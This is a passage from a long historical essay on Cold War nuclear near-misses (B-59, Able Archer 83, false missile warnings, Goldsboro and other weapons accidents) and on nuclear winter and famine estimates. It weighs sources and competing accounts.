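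McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later judged that the risk had been small because both leaders were prudent and in full control of their forces. The evidence supports him on their prudence, but the B-59 incident is a good reason to doubt that they had full control. Neither leader knew what was happening on the submarine, and Arkhipov calmed Savitsky without Khrushchev's involvement. Kennedy's own estimate of the risk is best taken as evidence of how frightened he was and why he looked for a settlement.

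### Able Archer 83

Relations between the superpowers were again very bad in the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The United States was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet commanders feared because they could strike with little warning. In November NATO, the Western military alliance, ended its yearly manoeuvres with Able Archer, a command-post exercise in which headquarters practised making decisions and sending messages without sending armies into the field.

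*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes the scenario of Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise. In the exercise, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO tried to stop them with a few nuclear strikes on East European cities, and when that failed it launched an all-out attack. NATO held such exercises every year, and the White House kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the senior American commanders out of this one to show that it was only a rehearsal.

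Some features of the exercise were new, however. British officials noted in a March 1984 summary, republished by the National Security Archive (2025), that NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the simulated forces had started at General Alert, but this time messages took them through each stage leading up to it. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* that some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Earlier that autumn, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

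The most detailed account of the Soviet reaction comes from Leonard Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe and later head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. He wrote a memorandum as he retired in January 1989, and the State Department's *Editorial Note*, an appendix to its official history, reproduced the text in 2021. American intercepts showed that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone to heightened readiness on the evening of 2 November. Their orders were to arm one squadron in every regiment and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If all the regiments complied, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron asked to leave off a jamming device because its load unbalanced the aircraft, which suggested to Perroots's analysts that the squadron was loading real war munitions for the first time.

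Perroots told his commander that the activity was unusual but that the evidence did not justify raising the alert level of American forces. A month later he received a report that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this in November. Two senior CIA officials who answered his memorandum thought that another officer in his place might have recommended a precautionary alert, with serious consequences.

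This resembles the chain of misreadings that Kahn had feared. An exercise led to a Soviet alert, and the chain stopped there because the Americans did nothing. But Perroots did nothing partly because he knew too little, so his decision is weak evidence that a well-informed officer would have been equally calm. It is also not clear evidence of exceptional restraint, since nobody has shown that his commander or anyone else at headquarters was pressing for an alert.

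His memorandum prompted an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the board's report, reviewed the whole episode and became public only in October 2015. It drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, according to Jones and colleagues. All the interviews were with American and British officials. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO attack. It was more cautious about how deep the fear had gone. It also criticized a May 1984 estimate in which American analysts had confidently dismissed the Soviet talk of war as propaganda.

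Miles looked at Warsaw Pact records, mainly from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and found no war scare among Soviet leaders. Most of the evidence that Moscow mistook the exercise for an attack goes back to the recollections of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. The most important is his recollection of a telegram that he said he saw on 8 or 9 November. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive.

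The alarm supposedly came from RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project to detect preparations for a nuclear attack from signs such as blood drives and full car parks at ministries. Miles shows that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its designers did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986, and a month before Able Archer the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterparts that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made.

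East German officers had a summary of the exercise scenario beforehand, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. A Soviet General Staff officer recalled that the military listened in on NATO's channels for releasing nuclear weapons and expected to recognize a real order.

Miles's best evidence about the top leadership is that the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union, discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November. The Politburo would have had to approve a pre-emptive strike, and it had held an emergency meeting over the Korean airliner. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was a member, said that the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. The General Staff had also readily accepted in September that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that an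 attack was coming.

These points make it unlikely that the Soviet leadership considered striking first, but they do less to explain the air alert. The evidence for the alert comes from intercepts and photographs, so doubts about Gordievsky do not affect it. Miles accepts that some units raised their readiness, and attributes this to routine signalling and the Soviet national holiday on 7 November. He adds that the alert ended on 9 November, when the exercise reached its nuclear phase and a commander who feared attack would have most wanted to stay on alert. That timing is less certain than he suggests. The board found that Soviet air forces suspended nearly all ordinary flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. The dates of the exercise are also disputed. The British summary gives 2 to 11 November, the National Security Archive's *War Scare* (2017) rejects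 those dates on the basis of an Air Force report, and Miles gives 7 to 11 November.

After Perroots's memorandum was published, Miles replied in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, that American intelligence conclusions cannot settle what the Warsaw Pact believed and that the deciding evidence must come from the Eastern bloc. That is a fair standard, but the most relevant files, those of the Soviet military and the KGB, are still largely closed. East German officials could have been calm about the exercise without knowing why the head of the Soviet air force had ordered an alert.

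One Soviet document partly meets his standard. In February 1984 a Colonel Levadov wrote in the General Staff's confidential journal that NATO's 1983 exercises were so realistic that "it was difficult to catch the difference" between training and preparation for large-scale aggression. The National Security Archive presents this as support for the war scare. It shows that a professional officer considered the confusion possible, but he was writing about a year of exercises and did not claim that anyone had mistaken Able Archer for an attack. The same posting, from November 2025, includes a CIA report on Soviet nuclear doctrine that left unresolved how far the scare was a real fear of war and how far Soviet agencies had used it for their own ends. The State Department's historians had also written that the motive for the Soviet alert "remains unclear". The department removed the pages containing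 that judgment and Perroots's memorandum from its official history after courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memorandum.

For the exercise to end in a nuclear explosion, Soviet commanders had to conclude that it was cover for an attack and persuade the Politburo of this. The Politburo then had to choose to strike first, and the forces had to carry out the order. There is no good evidence that anyone got past the first step, and Miles gives several reasons to think that nobody with authority to launch took even that one. An American alert could have made each step more likely. Once the Soviet Union had decided to strike, few steps would have remained before general war, because its doctrine called for a massive first strike. In 1962, by contrast, B-59's torpedo was a few orders away from use, but Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have had choices to make after it exploded.

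### The least alarming reading

Even if Savitsky never called for the torpedo and Arkhipov was describing only a hypothetical, American aircraft fired past a submarine whose captain had a nuclear weapon and instructions for using it. The captain needed a couple of minutes to understand that he was not under attack. The Americans thought they were following a procedure that Moscow had received. It is hard to read the testimony as less alarming than this without dismissing Arkhipov, the most reluctant witness. Even this reading supports the claim that a nuclear weapon could have gone off in 1962 without any decision by Kennedy or Khrushchev.

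Even if Miles is right about every Soviet leader in 1983, parts of the Soviet air force still armed their aircraft during a NATO exercise, whatever the reason. The American officer who had to advise on a response learned only weeks later that the preparations had included nuclear weapons. This supports the claim that the two sides could misread each other's readiness, but it does not show that war was near.

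Neither episode shows that general war was likely. But the B-59 incident supports Sagan's view that leaders' caution may not extend to the people who handle the weapons. Savitsky was afraid too, and if Ketov is right, his fear made him call for the torpedo.

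## False warnings and weapons accidents

B-59's captain and the Soviet air commanders of 1983 were reacting to real ships and a real exercise. A warning system can also indicate an attack when nobody has launched anything. By the early 1980s, both superpowers had networks of satellites, radars and computers that could produce such false alarms, and they would have only minutes to find the mistake.

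### From the sensor to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation into two false alarms, describes the American warning network. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars picked up the missile some minutes later. Heat and a radar echo are different physical signals, so something that fooled one kind of sensor should rarely have fooled the other. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, combined the data and sent the result to three other command posts. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the others were at the Pentagon and a backup site in Maryland. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent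 their data straight to all four posts, so officers there could compare NORAD's result with the original data.

Officers at the four posts then confer by telephone at up to three levels. Duty officers hold a missile display conference about any odd signal. A threat assessment conference brings in senior commanders and begins measures to protect the forces, and a missile attack conference brings in the president. In 1979 the duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. When Hart and Goldwater reported that October, nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

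A land-based missile takes half an hour to arrive, but one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner and might hit the command posts first. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, reckoned that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called his military assistant, Colonel William Odom, to report a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon. Odom wrote that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. In his memorandum of that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*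 (Odom, 1979), he noted that the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary, a step the officers considered.

A false warning normally becomes obvious within half an hour, because no warhead lands. Launch on warning means firing before then, on evidence of an incoming attack alone. The policy appeals to a state that keeps many missiles in fixed silos, since an enemy knows where they are and could destroy them on the ground. But a launched missile can't be recalled, so a false warning could start a war. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, pointed out that the procedures for assessment and decision have to be almost automatic, which leaves little or no time to recognize a false alarm, let alone correct it.

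American planners adopted such an option in the late 1970s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, argued that it weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

### Test data in November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) describes the pattern as unmistakably that of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

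Software that simulated an attack was running on NORAD's computers for a test and somehow reached the live display. Press reports mistakenly blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. NORAD staff had already recommended a separate computer for such tests, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds.

In a memorandum attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter how officers caught the error. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none, and the satellites showed no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed these anomalies within a minute because they had direct feeds from the sensors, and the threat assessment conference judged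 the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD was confident there was no attack. Either figure is well within the flight time of a land-based missile, but longer than Odom thought he had in October.

Ten fighters took off in the meantime, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Accounts conflict on how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown wrote that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any nuclear forces. He had the best access to the facts, but also a reason to reassure the president. Crews may have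 received the warning and prepared without a formal order, which would partly reconcile the accounts.

Brown also told Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone first. Yet test data entered the network as real twice more within four months. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at an unfinished radar site treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position the next day. Staff recognized both errors at once. Advance warning, which was part of the remedy, helped on 6 March because the organizers had told all the participants about the test 72 hours ahead.

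### A chip that wrote twos

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it soon reached 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 more, all of which had supposedly landed already. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The threat assessment conference ended after 32 minutes, and SAC stood down a minute later.

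NORAD constantly sent the other posts a filler message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed an attack.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers did not believe the warning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and each command post was seeing different numbers. All the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The officers therefore spent much of the half-hour finding the source of the error and making sure everyone knew the data were wrong, while the first precautions were already under way.

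On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. An automatic check installed after the first alarm failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown wrote to Carter, "I consider the situation to be very serious." NORAD then changed the format of the filler message and added a screen that showed its staff what they were sending out. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the separate test facility, which NORAD had wanted before the first alarm, cost $16 million.

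One famous story about these alarms is hard to date. Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the episode to November 1979 when it published the documents in 2012, while Kimball (2019), the director of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the rising numbers fit June, but the memoir's explanation, an exercise tape, fits November. The memoir may have merged two alarms, so it is weak evidence of how close either came to reaching the president.

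### Sunlight in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the satellite centre near Moscow. The alerts went to the General Staff automatically, but Petrov had ten minutes to judge whether they were real, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. After about five minutes, he decided they were not and recorded a malfunction. He always insisted the decision was more gut feeling than logic, as WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) reports, though he also said nobody would start a war with only five missiles.

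The satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as rocket flames. Software that should have filtered out such reflections failed, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. A technical analysis on armscontrol.ru infers that the Soviet Union responded the next year by assigning a second satellite, in a different orbit, to watch the same missile fields. At least one of the two satellites would then have a view free of reflections at any moment.

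No Soviet inquiry is public, so the story rests mainly on Petrov's account and the memoirs of a Soviet general. Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had confirmed the attack, a launch would still have required the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to act on a report of five missiles that no radar could detect. Petrov thought that none of his superiors would have contradicted him. He was in a position to judge that, but less able to know what Andropov would have ordered.

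On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators tracked a large rocket rising from the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The rocket looked somewhat like a missile from an American submarine, and a single missile could begin an attack by exploding at high altitude to blind the radars. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to the military command.

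The rocket was soon clearly flying away from Russia. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* estimates that the alarm lasted less than ten minutes and says Russia did not respond because satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. The activation of the briefcase is alarming, but the procedure required it, and we cannot tell from Yeltsin's remark whether anyone advised him to fire. Forden and colleagues were more worried about the next false alarm, because Russia's satellites and radars were breaking down. If either system failed, Russia could no longer use it to check the other.

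### The sceptics' reply

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They argued that starting bomber engines was a precaution and that senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before any attack. They thought the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machines' errors. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Peter Huessy, a defence consultant who supports keeping land-based missiles, uses their findings to dispute the claim that false warnings nearly led to war.

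The government's auditors at the GAO were more worried than the senators. They said in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" (GAO, 1985). These judgments are compatible with the senators'. An unneeded bomber take-off would have been a premature reaction, and a dangerous one if the Soviet Union had noticed it, but it would not have been the start of an American attack.

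The sceptics are right about 1979 and 1980 in an important respect, which is that the checks did not depend on the temperament of the people on duty. The faults were in NORAD's computers and communications, and engineers had already provided direct feeds from sensors that bypassed them. Petrov had less to rely on, because the fault was in the satellite itself and Soviet radars could detect an American missile only in the later part of its flight. The radars would eventually have contradicted the satellite, but only after much of the time to respond had gone.

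A more serious problem is that all four alarms came when nobody had a particular reason to expect an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alarm is 1,000 times more likely to appear if an attack is under way than if it is not. If the chance of an attack was one in a million before the alarm, the alarm raises it only to about 0.1%. If a crisis had already raised the chance to 1%, the same alarm raises it to about 91%. An officer who is right to dismiss an alarm on a quiet night might therefore believe the same alarm during a confrontation. Sagan similarly thought the American alarms could have ended worse at a time of serious tension or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

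On 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba toward Florida. Nothing exploded at the predicted time, and NORAD learned that the report was false. Sagan found that operators had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon. The officers deserve credit for not overreacting even during the crisis, but NORAD let test data onto live screens again 17 years later.

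### Goldsboro

Weapons accidents are a different danger because a bomb can explode even when nobody believes an attack is under way. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber with a fuel leak broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. Two hydrogen bombs fell from it, each with a yield of almost four megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The bombs had several devices meant to prevent an explosion until a crew deliberately dropped them on a target. When a bomb was released from the aircraft, metal rods pulled out of it, which started a timer and a low-voltage power source. A switch sensitive to air pressure then had to detect the fall. A crew member also had to turn the arm/safe switch from the cockpit, or no high voltage could reach the detonators.

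The break-up pulled the rods out of one bomb much as a real drop would have. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), the bomb then went through most of its sequence. The timer ran down, the pressure switch closed, the parachute opened, and the bomb sent a firing signal when its nose struck the ground. The arm/safe switch was still set to safe, and the bomb did not explode.

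The other bomb's parachute failed, and the bomb smashed into a muddy field. Its timer had run only partway. Jack ReVelle, who led the bomb disposal team, recalled that when his men dug out the arm/safe switch, it was set to arm. Later examination indicated that the impact had turned the switch and damaged the contacts it needed to work. The switch's position is therefore less frightening than it sounds, since the bomb was already breaking apart when the switch turned.

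Parker Jones reviewed the accident in 1969. He was a weapon-safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, and was correcting a popular book's claim that five of six safety devices had failed. Jones counted four devices on the first bomb. One gave no protection in the air and the break-up had defeated two others, which left what he called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the United States and a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during such a break-up could credibly have armed the bomb, and concluded that this model was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert.

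Other engineers accepted the same facts but thought the bomb had behaved as designed. The timer and the pressure switch are supposed to operate when a bomb falls, so it's misleading to call that a failure. The arm/safe switch is the device that distinguishes a deliberate drop from an accident, and it worked. Bill Stevens, a safety engineer at Sandia, acknowledged in one of the laboratory's own documentaries that both descriptions of the accident were fair.

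Jones has the stronger argument. A bomber breaking up in flight resembles a bomb release, so a single event could defeat several safety devices together. The four devices therefore gave much less protection than four independent ones would have. Another Sandia veteran said in the same documentary that switches of this kind had operated inadvertently in more than 30 incidents. Nobody has measured how likely the switch was to fail at Goldsboro, and this evidence doesn't establish it.

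### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in southern Spain, and seven men died. One bomb landed nearly intact, and another fell into the Mediterranean, where the US Navy took about 80 days to recover it. The conventional explosives in the other two went off on impact and scattered plutonium over fields and houses. Two years later, a B-52 with a fire in its cabin crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The explosives in all four of its bombs detonated and spread plutonium across the ice, but neither accident produced a nuclear explosion.

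The Damascus accident began in September 1980, when a technician working on a Titan II missile in Arkansas dropped a heavy socket, which fell down the silo and pierced a fuel tank. About eight hours later the missile exploded. The blast killed one airman and threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead landed nearby without exploding.

A nuclear explosion at Goldsboro or Damascus would have killed a great many people, and fallout could have reached cities far downwind. The disaster would still have been local or regional unless someone mistook the explosion for an attack. That was unlikely in either case, because the Air Force knew it had just lost a bomber at Goldsboro and had spent hours trying to save a leaking missile at Damascus.

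Thule was different because the base housed one of the main radars for detecting Soviet missiles. The bomber was circling there so that, if contact with the base was lost, its crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken communications link. Sagan pointed out that an accidental nuclear explosion at Thule would have destroyed the radar, cut communications and left no bomber crew to report what had happened. Officers in Colorado could have mistaken this for the start of a Soviet strike, so a flight meant to guard against one kind of false warning had made another kind possible.

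### Locks, links and explosives

Some of the engineering changes that followed guard against different dangers. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks prevent anyone from arming a weapon without entering a code. They protect against thieves and disobedient officers but are not designed for a fire or a crash. Their protection also depends on how their owners use them. Blair reported that SAC kept the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, but the Air Force denies this.

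Designers dealt with accidents by changing the explosive and the wiring. A nuclear weapon needs its conventional explosive to compress the core evenly from all sides. A weapon is "one-point safe" if setting off the explosive at a single point has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT. The accidents at Palomares and Thule tested this property when the explosives in six bombs went off without producing a nuclear yield.

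In 1968 the Defense Department also required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million for a weapon exposed to an accident. Engineers at Sandia met this standard by enclosing the parts needed for detonation behind an electrical barrier. The only way through is a "strong link", a sturdy switch that opens the path only when it receives a particular pattern of signals, which a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier they placed "weak links", components that are needed for detonation and fail in a fire before the barrier or the strong link does. Designers also adopted explosives that impact or fire is unlikely to set off.

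The first bomb with these links entered service in 1977, but older models remained in use for many years. According to Schlosser, Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, pressed for their withdrawal or modification from the early 1970s, while the Air Force put other spending first. Some of the weapons that worried him stayed on alert bombers until about 1990. The Defense Department lists 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. If every weapon involved had met the one-in-a-million standard, the combined chance of a nuclear explosion would have been roughly 1 in 30,000, counting one weapon per accident. But most of those weapons were built before the standard existed, and no comparable figure is available for them.

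### Recovery and margins

A long run of false alarms that ended harmlessly is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The GAO counted five threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, all of which ended harmlessly. Even if each alarm had a 45% chance of going further, all five would end harmlessly 5% of the time. Applying the same test to the 147 conferences about possible threats rules out a chance above about 2% per conference. Neither result gives the chance of war, because several steps remained after each alarm and a dangerous day might not resemble the days in the sample.

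The margin of safety in each case depended on what could stop the failure. It was wide in 1979 and 1980, when several people at separate posts could see that the sensors contradicted the screen. It was thin at Goldsboro, where the one remaining switch was of a type known to malfunction. Petrov's case falls in between, because he was the first to judge the warning, but more senior people and slower sensors could still have checked it after him.

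The aftermath of each failure is also mixed evidence. Brown's assurance of November 1979 proved wrong the following March, and the first repair of June 1980 failed within three days, much as Sagan would expect. By July Brown was warning Carter that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert. But Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. If so, the later repairs and procedures reduced the danger, even though they did not stop the errors.

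Human doubt caught many of these errors, but Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews of June 1980 could have coped with a real attack that began amid stray data. Officers who doubt their screens help prevent accidental war, but they also make launch on warning less reliable. A state whose forces can survive a first strike does not need to launch on warning, because it can wait to see whether anything lands.

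## Whether nuclear war would have ended civilization

If one of these crises or false alarms had led to general war, the harm might have been limited to mass death in the countries under attack. It might also have led to global collapse, with states, trade and farming breaking down even in places that no missile had hit, or to human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) point out in *Extinction of the human species* that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

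Ruin means a loss with no recovery, so it includes extinction but only those collapses that are permanent. A collapse that lasted three centuries before new cities and universities arose would be the worst event in history, but it would not be ruin. An estimate of billions of deaths is therefore not enough to show whether a war would have ended civilization.

Few people dispute that a general war would have devastated the countries attacked. In the largest war that Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues modelled in 2022, the explosions alone kill 360 million people, about 5% of the world's population. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a notice from Stanford's CISAC for a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, also puts deaths from explosions in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the number from fallout. If that ratio is right, the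 fallout that Russell and Einstein warned of in 1955 would have killed tens of millions but would not have ended humanity by itself. The main threat to countries far from the war is smoke, which their manifesto did not mention.

### From a burning city to a failed harvest

In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would darken and cool the whole planet. This depends on a chain of events, some of which researchers understand much better than others.

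The chain begins when a nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat, which can set fire to materials kilometres away, though hills, buildings and haze block some of it. The blast wave that follows starts more fires by wrecking buildings but can also blow out flames. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, concludes that scientists do not understand well how the blast affects the fires. How many cities burn also depends on the attackers' choice of targets, which no physical model can predict.

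The next factor is the fuel load, the mass of burnable material per unit area. Researchers have few measurements of it for modern cities. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, explains that Toon's team estimated it for South Asia from population density and data on richer countries, then halved the result. Wartime Hamburg had between 12 and 47 grams of wood per square centimetre, but those figures are a poor guide to a city of concrete towers and plastic furniture.

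With enough fuel and little wind, many fires can merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in strong winds from every side. Judging from the fires of the Second World War, this takes at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, with about half the buildings in an area of more than a square kilometre burning at once. Hiroshima had a firestorm but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven terrain. No other cities have been attacked with nuclear weapons, so history is little help in predicting how often a firestorm would form.

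The column then has to lift the soot into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, where it can stay for years. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. Moisture in the plume releases heat as it condenses, which pushes the smoke higher, but it can also fall as rain and bring the soot down.

A simplified formula for the mass of soot that gets through is

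M = A × F × b × s × (1 − r)

where A is the burned area, F the fuel load, b the share of that fuel that burns, s the share of the burned fuel that becomes soot, and r the share of the soot that rain removes on the way up. Suppose that 100 fires each burn 13 square kilometres, the area that burned in Hiroshima, and consume 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre. If 3% of that fuel becomes soot, an illustrative figure, and rain removes a fifth of the soot, about 5 Tg remains. If the fires consume only 1 gram per square centimetre, the result is about 0.3 Tg. Errors also multiply. If each of the first four factors could be wrong by a factor of two, M could be 16 times too high or too low.

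Soot that reaches the upper atmosphere can climb further on its own. Because it is black, it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it. Scientists observed smoke doing this after large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, which is good evidence that the mechanism is real. But those fires put no more than about 0.02 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war that Xia's team considered.

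The cooling is the best-understood step. The National Academies call scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust" compared with the rest of the chain, although the size and coating of the soot particles affect how long they stay up and how much light they block. Colder, darker and drier growing seasons then reduce harvests. Whether famine follows depends on what people do, including whether governments ration food, exporters keep selling it and farmers can switch crops in time. The National Academies find that human behaviour is the largest source of uncertainty both in the choice of targets and in the response to hunger.

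### From TTAPS to South Asia

Paul Crutzen and John Birks proposed in 1982 that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky at noon. A year later Richard Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the TTAPS study, named for their initials, which made "nuclear winter" famous. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, a historian's account of the debate, Ross (2025) writes that these early studies predicted freezing temperatures in summer.

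TTAPS treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which store heat and would reduce any cooling. Better models later in the decade predicted milder cooling, and some researchers began to describe a nuclear autumn. Ross reports that the large studies of those years weakened the most extreme predictions but still supported the view that a war between the superpowers would cool the planet catastrophically. Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist who strongly favoured American nuclear superiority, argued that there were too many uncertainties to know whether cooling would follow, though he did not directly deny that it might.

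Interest faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when several of the original researchers and some younger colleagues used modern climate models to study two kinds of war. They found that a war between the United States and Russia could still produce cooling as great as that of the coldest part of the last ice age, despite much smaller arsenals. They also studied a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They assumed that the fires would put 5 million tonnes (5 Tg) of soot into the upper atmosphere.

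In 2014 Michael Mills and colleagues simulated the South Asian war again. According to Hess, they found the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years, growing seasons up to 40 days shorter, and a loss of 20 to 50% of the ozone over populated areas, which would let in more ultraviolet light. Hess calls this a global nuclear winter, while Ross writes that the cooling from such a war would fall short of one. The term has no agreed threshold, so temperatures and harvests are a better basis for comparing studies.

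### Five billion deaths

Xia's team extended the calculation to famine. They considered six wars, each lasting a week, and used one climate model to estimate temperature, rain and sunlight in the years that followed. They fed the results into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and another of ocean fisheries. From these they estimated how many calories each country would have.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
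|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

The first five rows represent wars between India and Pakistan. The last assumes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. The widely quoted estimates that over 2 billion people could die after a South Asian war and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia come from these scenarios. The second figure is about 80% of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied, based on 2010 data.

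With 150 Tg of soot, farmland cools by up to 14.8 °C, and calories from the main crops fall by around 90% in the third and fourth years. American, Russian and Chinese food supplies each fall by about 99%. India keeps about a third of its supply. Australia does much better than most countries because it lives largely on wheat once trade stops, and in the model the cooling barely affects its wheat or even helps it.

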